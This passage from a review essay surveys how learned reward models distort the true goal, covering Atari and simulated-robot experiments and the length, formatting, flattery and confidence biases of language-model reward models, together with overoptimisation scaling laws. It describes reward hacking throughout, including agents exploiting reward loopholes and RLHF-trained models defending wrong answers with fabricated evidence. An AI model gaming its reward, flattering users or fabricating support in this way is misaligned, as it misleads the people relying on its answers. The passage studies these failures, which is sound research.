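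The second route Pang and colleagues describe is the same error on a smaller scale. They trained a translation system with a reward model that scored each word, based on errors experts had marked in earlier translations. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, presumably because there is little to get wrong in an ellipsis. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The translations' similarity to human references never exceeded 21.0 on the usual scale, compared with 23.1 for a system trained only by imitation.

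### What a network learns first, and what the policy does with it

The regression example gave the network its two features, but a real network has to discover them. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses that step in a simple setting. Each input is a list of d independent random numbers, and the true reward depends on only one weighted combination of them. A network with one hidden layer has to find that combination from noisy reward scores rather than comparisons.

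How hard this is depends on how the reward varies with the combination. If the reward tends to rise with the combination, even a randomly initialised network gets a usable signal. If the reward is highest in the middle and falls off equally on both sides, the two are uncorrelated, and the network has to learn from the reward's correlation with the square of the combination. The information exponent is roughly the lowest power of the combination that correlates with the reward. The higher it is, the weaker the signal at the start of training.

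Higuchi and colleagues weight each training example by e^(y/β), where y is its noisy reward, using the same exponential that appears in the KL-penalised optimum. This stretches the top of the reward scale, which can reveal a correlation at a lower power. The generative exponent, p, is the lowest power at which any such transformation can reveal one. With the weighting, the number of examples needed to start finding the combination grows roughly in proportion to d if p is 1 or 2, and as d^(p−1) if p is larger. For an input of 1,000 numbers (d = 1,000), lowering the exponent from 3 to 2 would reduce the number of examples needed from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring constants.

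If β is very large, all examples get nearly equal weight and the benefit fades, but if it is very small, training concentrates on a few high-scoring examples before the network has found the right combination. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a moderate β works and doesn't have to grow with d.

These results suggest that a reward network learns features sooner when their relationship to the reward is simple. But the setting contains one useful feature and no misleading one, so it can't show that the network would favor a simple, misleading feature over a complicated, accurate one.

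The second half of the analysis concerns the policy. Higuchi and colleagues bound the true reward lost through fitting errors by a quantity proportional to

(error in the learned reward) / β

multiplied by a factor that grows when the training examples poorly cover the outputs that the new policy favours. A lower β aims at higher rewards but magnifies the errors, so they derive a range of acceptable values instead of recommending the lowest one. The bound is worse when an earlier, imperfect reward model sets the weights on the training examples, because the fit then concentrates on whatever that model overrated.

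### Are the misleading features also the easy ones?

A feature can be "easy" for a rater or reward model to detect, or "easy" for the policy to produce. In the regression example, length gets its weight because it is measured exactly and quality is not, which explains why rewards favour features that are easy to detect. The example doesn't show that the policy can lengthen its answers more easily than it can improve them.

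That depends on how much the policy's own answers vary. With the fitted reward from the example and a starting model whose answers vary in length independently of their quality, the KL-penalised optimum raises average quality by 0.43/β and average length by 0.29/β times the variance of length. If length and quality vary equally, length accounts for 18% of the gain in learned reward. If length has three times the standard deviation of quality, it accounts for two thirds. The reward model is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from its weights alone which features are easy to reach.

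Pang and colleagues come closest to showing a feature both misleading and easy. In one of their Sudoku data sets, 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated digit among the last nine, so a reward model could score almost perfectly by checking those nine digits for repeats. The table covers the grids the generator produced in its first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Generated grid | Number | Average reward |
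|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine digits | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Avoiding repeats in the last nine digits is much easier than making every row, column and box consistent. It added about 0.31 to the reward, while getting everything else right added only 0.016. This looks like misled learning, because the same reward model still gave valid grids a higher average score than invalid ones. However, the counts cover only early training, and some individual invalid grids may have outscored valid ones.

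The paper leaves for future work the question of how easily policies exploit such features in general. In other work, the link between these features and policies exploiting them is mostly an assumption.

Some misleading behaviour takes skill. For example, an agent has to know how to suppress error messages before it can hide a failure that way. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend incorrect answers with more convincing fabricated or selective evidence. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed. Almost any language model can pad an answer, but arguing well for a false one takes ability, so this kind of misleading signal probably becomes easier to produce as models improve.

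## Learned rewards in games and simulated robots

In a video game or a robot simulation, software computes the true reward. Researchers can train one agent on that reward and another on a reward fitted to comparisons between clips, then score both agents by the true reward. They can also replace the human rater with software that always labels the clip with the higher true reward as better. These labels contain no human error, so any failure comes from the reward model or from the policy's training.

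Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and used small networks, so their scores don't indicate what current systems can do. But they let researchers compare the learned reward with the true reward, which is rarely possible with language models because no program can compute the true reward for an essay.

### Learned rewards that matched the true one

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour. They trained the reward model and the policy together, collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 human comparisons the agent didn't learn to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short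 clips of that game are confusing.

Human labels did unusually well on two tasks. On Ant, a simulated walking robot, they clearly beat synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues had asked raters to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, and they think this guidance explains the advantage. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent has to pass other cars but seldom does so through random exploration. Raters tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's score.

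Useful shaping is a plausible explanation for both results, but Christiano and colleagues did not test it, and each human result is a single run. Enduro scores in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) offer some independent support. With synthetic labels, which contain no such guidance, Christiano's policy-gradient agent scored 0, while an agent that learned the values of actions scored about 1,600. So the game could be learned without shaping, and the raters had probably made up for the first algorithm's poor exploration. If so, that agent would have stalled with the true reward, and the reward learned from their labels prevented this.

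With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents on the robot tasks also did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives positive rewards to behavior that usually comes before a high reward. A comparison provides information about a clip's total reward but not about when in the clip the agent earned it, so the model can assign reward slightly early, which guides the agent toward the high reward.

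Learned rewards also succeeded in the more recent *MAPL* (2026), in which the language model GPT-5-mini compared 500 pairs of walking attempts for each reward model. Robots trained on the resulting rewards performed at least as well as those trained on a well-tuned written reward on every terrain, and better on some. However, a competing method's preference rewards could not produce useful walking on their own. Neither method used human raters, so these results don't show how human errors would affect rewards learned from comparisons.

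### Raters who tried to guide the agent

Ibarz and colleagues ran their main experiments on nine Atari games. Most of their agents began by imitating an expert's recorded games, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most games, human and synthetic labels gave similar results. Human labels were better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

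In Pong and Breakout, the raters gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The short clips may have contributed, since a clip of under two seconds often shows a hit without showing how the rally ends. Dropping the ball could then earn more learned reward than keeping it in play, because the restart offered an easy hit, so this looks like a changed optimum. The racing boat's reward had the same flaw, but it came from a game designer's code instead of human judgements.

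In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross dangerous rooms to collect keys and treasure. Raters marked down clips in which it died, although the game's score doesn't penalise dying, and the agent became passive. Random labelling mistakes also contributed. Raters mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and when Ibarz and colleagues added errors at those rates to synthetic labels, performance fell only a little in most games but sharply in this one. They did not report how the human-trained reward model would have scored a successful run. If the penalty for dying outweighed all the later rewards, staying put was the best policy under that model, but if it only discouraged the first attempts, the agent was misled.

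Ibarz and colleagues also found that raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference created what they call reward pits, which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour, although they had expected it to help in games that need a lot of exploration. One likely reason is that the reward model's input was only four stacked frames, which didn't show whether the agent had already been rewarded for approaching a ladder. The agent could therefore walk away and come back to get the reward again. Unless walking away loses as much reward as approaching gains, this is the same flaw as in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle reward, and the optimal policy has changed. A pit that gives its reward only once could still mislead a learner, and the published results don't show which kind trapped the agent.

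Rewarding apparent progress led to both the success in Enduro and the failures in other games. In Enduro, progress towards passing a car usually leads to passing it. But in a maze of rooms, a rater who sees only 1.7 seconds of movement may have little idea whether that movement leads anywhere.

### When comparisons lose the size of a reward

Synthetic labels remove the raters' misguided help, but a reward model fitted to them can still distort the true reward. The table compares scores for agents trained on such a model with scores for agents trained on the true reward. Both groups started from the same kind of expert recordings.

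| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

As Ibarz and colleagues point out, this comparison isn't fair, because the reward model learned from labels on less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the other agents received the true reward at every step. The agent trained on the learned reward still did better in two games.

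The worst result was in Seaquest, where agents learned to earn an easy reward but not a harder one. The player commands a submarine and earns points by shooting enemies or by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. Agents trained on the learned reward kept shooting and never learned to surface. A synthetic label records only which of two clips earned more points, so comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The reward model therefore underestimated how much more the divers were worth than the enemies.

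The experimenters' hand-written rules also contributed. They hid the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, and the extra time for shooting more than made up for that penalty. Both flaws suggest that the behavior earning the most reward had changed.

The reward model's fit to the comparisons was a poor guide to its usefulness. Enduro's reward model had the worst fit of the nine because it couldn't predict the label when two clips differed by a single point. But it had learned that crashes were bad, and the agent drove well.

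### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

A reward model that works for the agent it was trained alongside may fail when used to train a new one. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In example runs from these three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

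That pattern is hard to explain as misled learning, because the agent had already reached better play before training moved it to worse play that the reward model scored higher. Expert play might have scored higher still, so the best policy under the true reward could also have been the best under the model. The labels were synthetic, so human error did not cause the problem. Ibarz and colleagues trace it to reward models that get total reward roughly right but its timing wrong. Giving reward early may have helped Christiano's robots, but an agent can exploit it if it can collect the early reward repeatedly without finishing the task.

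In the original runs, fresh labels closed these loopholes. Once the agent used a bad trick often, the trick appeared in the clips and was marked down. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting reward hacking while labels kept arriving.

Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they collected every label at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned to penalize losing a point but not to reward winning one, and the agent played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. An endless rally is as good as a win under such a reward, so this too is a fault in the reward's optimum.

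McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, made this kind of retraining their main test. One experiment used a grid of 400 squares, with a wall across the middle that had a narrow gap. The true reward favoured staying in the inner half. The first agent spent nearly all its time there, so the comparisons gave little information about the outer half, and the reward model sometimes gave squares there high scores for no reason. McKinney and colleagues then directly computed the best policy for each learned reward, allowing for a little randomness in its choices. Some of these policies earned almost no true reward.

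They computed the policy instead of training it, so the failures could not have come from a learner that stalled during training. This makes the result the clearest demonstration that a learned reward can change which policy is optimal. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in this grid because the models seldom gave falsely high scores in the same places. Averaging made almost no difference to the first agent, whose performance had shown no sign of the problem.

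Their other main experiment points towards misled learning. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot whose true reward is mostly its forward speed. McKinney and colleagues trained the first agent for between one and eight million steps, always with 2,000 comparisons. With more training, the first agent ran better, but new agents later trained on its reward model ran worse. In the longest training runs, the comparisons overwhelmingly showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent needs to know first. If so, good running may still have had the highest learned reward. Comparing the learned reward for both agents' behaviour would have settled this, but they did not report it.

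A robot's planner can also use a learned reward directly, without training a policy on it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) examines how planners exploit rewards learned from human preferences. *CriticHack* (2026) does the same for robot policies trained on rewards computed from images. Both test the reward model under optimisation, as McKinney and colleagues recommended.

### Accurate reward models that prefer the wrong behaviour

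Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward, then scored both policies with both rewards, a check that most of these studies omit. The labels were synthetic, and the largest data sets had 52,326 comparisons per task. The clips came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in.

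In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the next two tasks, a robot feeds a patient or scratches an itch on the patient's arm, and the last uses the same running robot as McKinney and colleagues. Each cell gives the result for the policy trained on the learned reward, then for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward | Success rate |
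|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 190.6 / 816.0 | 1,236.7 / 3,446.6 | 33% / 86% |

In the first three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, so the optimum had changed. These reward models had correctly predicted 93% to 98% of comparisons not seen in training.

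In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the learned reward strongly preferred the good policy, but training on it produced a bad one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning and expect longer training and better settings to fix it. The result is consistent with the learned reward misleading the agent during training, though they did not identify any particular reward that attracted the agent. It also makes the same explanation more likely for the HalfCheetah failures that McKinney and colleagues found, although the two studies used different reward models.

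The arm in Reacher learned to fold up and spin as fast as it could. In the training clips, faster movement went with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. That weight had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the spinning arm moved much faster than anything in the clips. In Feeding, nearly every clip showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot could get more reward by carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

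Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used. Removing the other inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the policy, and the damage grew almost in proportion to how many remained. In Feeding it didn't help, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.
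- **Label noise.** Simulated raters who chose by the Bradley–Terry formula mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The reward model's test accuracy stayed high, but the policy became much worse. In Feeding, a noisy reward model was closer to the true reward than a noise-free one on the training clips (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165) and further away on the behaviour that the policies went on to produce (0.164 against 0.130). The distance ignores scale and potential-based shaping.
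- **Hidden state.** When the reward model for Feeding couldn't detect the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. It succeeded 4% of the time and earned a true reward of −120.8, compared with 97% and 126.1 when the reward model had full information. A policy that couldn't detect the food either, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time.

The 97% in the hidden-state comparison is much higher than the 60% in the table, so the two Feeding experiments must have differed in some other way. The hidden-state comparison still shows that the reward model needed to detect the food, even though the policy could manage without doing so.

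More data didn't reliably help. With noisy labels, going from 7,140 comparisons to 52,326 seemed to make results worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. The robot still failed at itch scratching with more comparisons, a larger reward network, noise-free labels and only relevant inputs. It did much better when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model an extra input that indicated whether the robot had just completed a scratch. The model's existing inputs already contained enough information to determine this, but it had relied on simpler cues.

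A penalty for straying from the training clips didn't help either, because the agent learned to exploit errors in the penalty. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues also spent 50 rounds adding labels on the current policy's behaviour, but the policy remained poor. This conflicts with the Atari result. Ibarz and colleagues labelled throughout training, in as many as 500 rounds, while Tien and colleagues started from a reward model that was already faulty. It is unclear whether this explains the difference.

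Spinning an arm is probably easier than placing it on a target, but spinning also scored higher under the learned reward. That higher score could explain the result without a bias towards easy behaviour.

### A cue that is satisfied by standing still

*Confusing Minigrid*, a set of tasks from *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), includes a misleading cue that is very easy to reach. An agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In successful attempts the agent stops at the goal, so still water is a good sign of success in the training data, but the agent can produce it by stopping anywhere.

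Chen and colleagues collected all comparisons before training the policy, and at most a tenth of the recorded attempts had low returns. Standard preference learning then gave very uneven results. On a version with a strip of lava to cross, the average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. In a separate set, six of 25 runs failed. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons instead of 300.

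Whether this is a changed optimum depends on how much reward the model also gives for being at the goal. Suppose it gives 1 for each step with still water, the goal is ten steps away, the episode never ends and the discount factor is 0.98, as in the experiment. Stopping immediately has a discounted return of 50, and walking to the goal before stopping has a return of about 41. If the model gives an extra 0.23 or more per step at the goal, walking there is better. An agent that still stops at once under that reward is misled, because stopping brings reward from the first step, while walking means going without it until the agent reaches the goal. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to reward models that had learned the false cue in place of the real goal, which suggests a changed optimum, but they did not publish the scores that would confirm it.

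### False rewards that trap an agent near the start

The clearest case of misled learning comes from a study without human feedback. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines rewards from vision-language models, networks trained to match images with text. Such a model rewards an agent when its recent behaviour looks similar to a written instruction. It often gives high scores to behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, such as completing only half of it or doing the steps in the wrong order.

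Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of these errors by replacing the model with simulated rewards in the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. An accurate version rewarded the agent for completing each instruction in the right order. A second version also gave small rewards for coming near each target, and a third rewarded the agent for completing instructions in any order. All the agents in the table also received an exploration bonus. The last column shows how much reward they collected throughout training, so a higher figure means faster learning.

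| Added reward | Reached the exit | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Accurate | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small payments near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Payments in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The third version's final instruction was to walk left to the door. The agent kept pursuing the reward for this instruction, although it couldn't leave without the key. Completing every instruction would still have produced the highest total under the reward it trained on. The agent remained stuck for the whole training time, even with the exploration bonus, which was enough by itself to get every agent to the exit.

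This supports the idea that false rewards near the starting point can trap a learner even when completing the task gives a larger reward. It does not show how often a reward function fitted to human comparisons gives false rewards there. Huang and colleagues chose tasks with extremely rare rewards, and they accept that this may exaggerate the harm. In other tasks, rewarding partly correct behaviour might help the agent explore.

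Real vision-language rewards did badly too. On a navigation task that required visiting several objects in order, an agent without them scored 24.9, and agents with them scored 12.4 and 19.4. Those experiments don't show whether the added rewards changed which policy was optimal or misled the agents during learning.

### The same bonus in both kinds of reward

The most direct test would be to add the same misleading bonus to a hand-written reward and to the preferences used to train a learned reward, then compare the two agents. No published experiment seems to have done this.

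*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) comes close to testing this question. It takes flawed hand-written rewards from the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, corrects them using preferences, and compares the results with rewards learned entirely from preferences. The corrected rewards gave better policies from far fewer preference comparisons. But the simulated raters judged by the true reward, so the flaws were only in the hand-written rewards.

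The Ant task comes closest to a natural experiment. Both the written reward and the raters' instructions favoured staying upright, and the agent learned more from the raters' version. This suggests that people can apply a helpful rule more sensibly than a simple formula does, but it isn't evidence of what would happen with a harmful rule.

A reward model learned from comparisons might not even preserve the size of the bonus. In the corridor, the written reward gives 0.1 for the coin and 1 for the goal. A rater who always picks the clip with more reward will prefer the goal to the coin, and the coin to an empty stretch of corridor. The rater would make the same choices if the coin were worth 0.9. A reward model fitted to these choices could therefore give the coin almost any value between zero and the value of the goal, and above about 0.92 the coin becomes the better destination. So a bonus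 that only misleads the agent under the written reward could change the optimal policy under the learned one. Raters who choose less consistently when two clips are close in value would give the model some information about size, so noisy labels are better than perfect ones in this respect.

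## Language models trained on human feedback

For language models, researchers usually can't run the checks that worked for Reacher and Feeding. They can still estimate how much of a policy's gain during RLHF comes from a feature that is easy to count and produce. Length is the obvious candidate, because any language model can write longer responses.

### How much of the gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's judgements of answers to open-ended questions, and Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse reply.

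They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average learned reward in each band before and after training. If training had only made answers longer, the averages within the bands would have stayed the same. The table shows the share of the total reward gain that came from within the bands. The win rates are against the starting model, as judged by language models instead of humans.

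| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same, with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is not very reliable, because answers grew so much during training that few length bands contained answers from both before and after it. The 15% from the run with the stronger penalty is probably the better figure. Stack's share is higher because its answers started close to the length limit and couldn't grow much.

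The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with

1 − |length / L − 1|

This reward depends only on an answer's length and is highest at exactly L tokens. Policies trained on it beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did.

But the judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length wrote answers averaging 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing more.

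### Overpaid and within reach

The training data favored longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56% of the choices in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the learned reward correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. As in the regression example, a poor measure of quality allowed length to influence the reward more. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of unseen choices.

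Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently the reward models scored each training pair over several passes through the data. In most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed nearly equal. When the models were confident, they mostly favored the longer answer, even when that was a mistake. Length was therefore easy for the reward model to learn. It was also easy for the policy to produce, because reward among the answers it already wrote correlated largely with length.

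Singhal and colleagues had little success steering the policy away from longer answers. They tried tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, penalising length and discarding long answers. In every run that trained properly, answers were still longer than the starting model's and earned less learned reward than in the standard run. Penalising length or discarding long answers often stopped the reward from rising at all. Either these reward models rewarded little besides length, or the policy couldn't find other ways to raise the reward.

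Changing the preference data worked better, but not on every dataset. On Stack, a reward model trained on length-balanced data led to answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's. These answers won 57% of comparisons with the standard run's, which suggests that the policy could learn other features once the reward for them was clearer. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the reward's correlation with length, and the resulting policy lost to the standard one.

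### Longer answers can be better

A longer answer may contain an example or a warning that the reader needed, and then it deserves its higher reward. Researchers deal with this objection by comparing answers at equal length. The 20-token bands do so for the learned reward. For judges' verdicts, a common tool is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the benchmark AlpacaEval. In simplified form, it fits

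log-odds that the judge picks A over B = A's advantage + c × (length of A − length of B)

and reports the win rate that A would have if the length difference were zero. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4, and the fit attributes 0.3 of that to extra length. Its length-controlled win rate is about 52%.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy itself until its probabilities fit people's choices. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long as either. Park and colleagues then added a penalty per token and loosened the limit on how far the policy could move. The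 resulting policies' answers were as short as those of a much more tightly limited policy, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. So the model had learned something besides length from people's choices, and it didn't need longer answers to benefit from it.

Controlling for length can also remove a real improvement if the extra words carry extra content. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. A length penalty can also shift the bias to some other feature. It is better to keep the substance of an answer fixed and change only its length.

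### Length and formatting in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran that test on school mathematics problems, where they could check whether an answer was right. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length, and a padded version of the right answer nearly three times as long. An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa network, was no better than chance at choosing the right answer over the wrong one, but it did much better when the right answer was padded. Several newer models, by contrast, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

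On open-ended prompts with 64 candidate answers each, the absolute correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The prompts and policies differ, so the size of the drop means little, but length doesn't dominate the newer scores as it did the older ones.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result in *BiasReducer*. They took votes from a public site where people compare chatbots, and kept cases in which people had preferred the shorter, less formatted answer. Five reward models agreed with the voters on only 20% to 51% of these pairs. One of the worst, at 23%, belongs to the same Skywork family as three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested.

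Because of how Liu and colleagues built this test, reward models score lower on it than they ordinarily would. A reward model that always chose the longer, more formatted answer would score 0%, even if that rule matched most votes elsewhere. The result still shows that reward models often give more weight to style than to whatever voters liked about the plainer answer. Together with the mathematics test, it also suggests that the same reward model can favour length in conversation and penalise it in a proof.

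Formatting, like length, is easy to add and count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it by the number of paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks. In the controlled rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, so most of the models' choices of lists weren't errors.

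Rewards based on written checklists can favour length in the same way. Some developers now have a language model grade answers against such a checklist. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Mahmoud and colleagues found answers grew longer under this kind of grading too. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, which carried 90.2% of the weight, but length had no such link with items that require something to be absent.

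### Flattery and confidence

The objection about length also applies to warmth, since agreeing with a user is right when the user is right. Fein and colleagues therefore tested both correct and incorrect suggestions from users. They used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion and checked whether the model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
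|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Flattery doesn't explain all of the shortfall. The DeBERTa model dropped the correct answer 40% of the time when the user endorsed it, so almost any change to the prompt seems to disrupt its judgments. AllenAI's model is a better example of the bias, because it nearly always agrees with a user who is right and usually agrees with one who is wrong. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the agreement with wrong suggestions, agreement with right ones also fell or other problems appeared.

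All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it opened with "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer had that opening. A policy can drop a few words of doubt about as easily as it can make any other change, and much more easily than it can identify when the doubt is justified.

Language models used as judges may favor flattering answers more than reward models do. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, while three commercial models used as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

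### The overoptimisation curve

These measurements concern reward models that no policy is being trained against. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier studied how quality changes as a policy optimises a learned reward increasingly hard. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

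They optimised against each proxy in two ways: with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and starting policies. The true reward, measured from its starting level, followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

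where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement learning peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

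The best-of-n curve is good evidence that the proxy's ranking was wrong near the top. Best-of-n sampling has no learner that could stall, because it takes the highest-scoring answer in the sample. If the true reward falls as n grows, the answers the proxy ranks highest must be worse than those it ranks slightly lower. The reinforcement learning curve agrees with this, since the policy reached better behaviour and then left it for behaviour that the proxy scored higher. Neither curve rules out a good answer that the proxy would score higher still but that is too rare to appear in any sample.

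The experiment also leaves out errors that come from the human ratings. The true reward was a reward model, so if it had learned from human raters to score longer responses higher, the experiment counted length as quality. Gao and colleagues name this mismatch between labels and human intentions as the main limitation of their work.

The curve shows almost nothing about ease, because it plots reward against distance and doesn't show which features changed. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate how a proxy can fail outside its training data, and they mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. But they didn't measure how much length contributed to the curve. One of their results is weak evidence against the role of ease, since it compares only two policy sizes. A policy with six billion parameters starts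 out writing better answers than one with 1.2 billion, so it should reach good behaviour more easily. Yet the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same.

The newest follow-up makes it harder still to find ease in the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

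σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The gain stops growing with K once K exceeds the logarithm, so the amount of data determines how far it is worth optimising. Adding data helps slowly. If p is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy. Responses in this theory have no length, tone or other features, and none is easier to improve than another. If a theory without such features predicts the peaks this well, their growth can't be evidence that policies drift toward easy features.

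### Do easy features come first?

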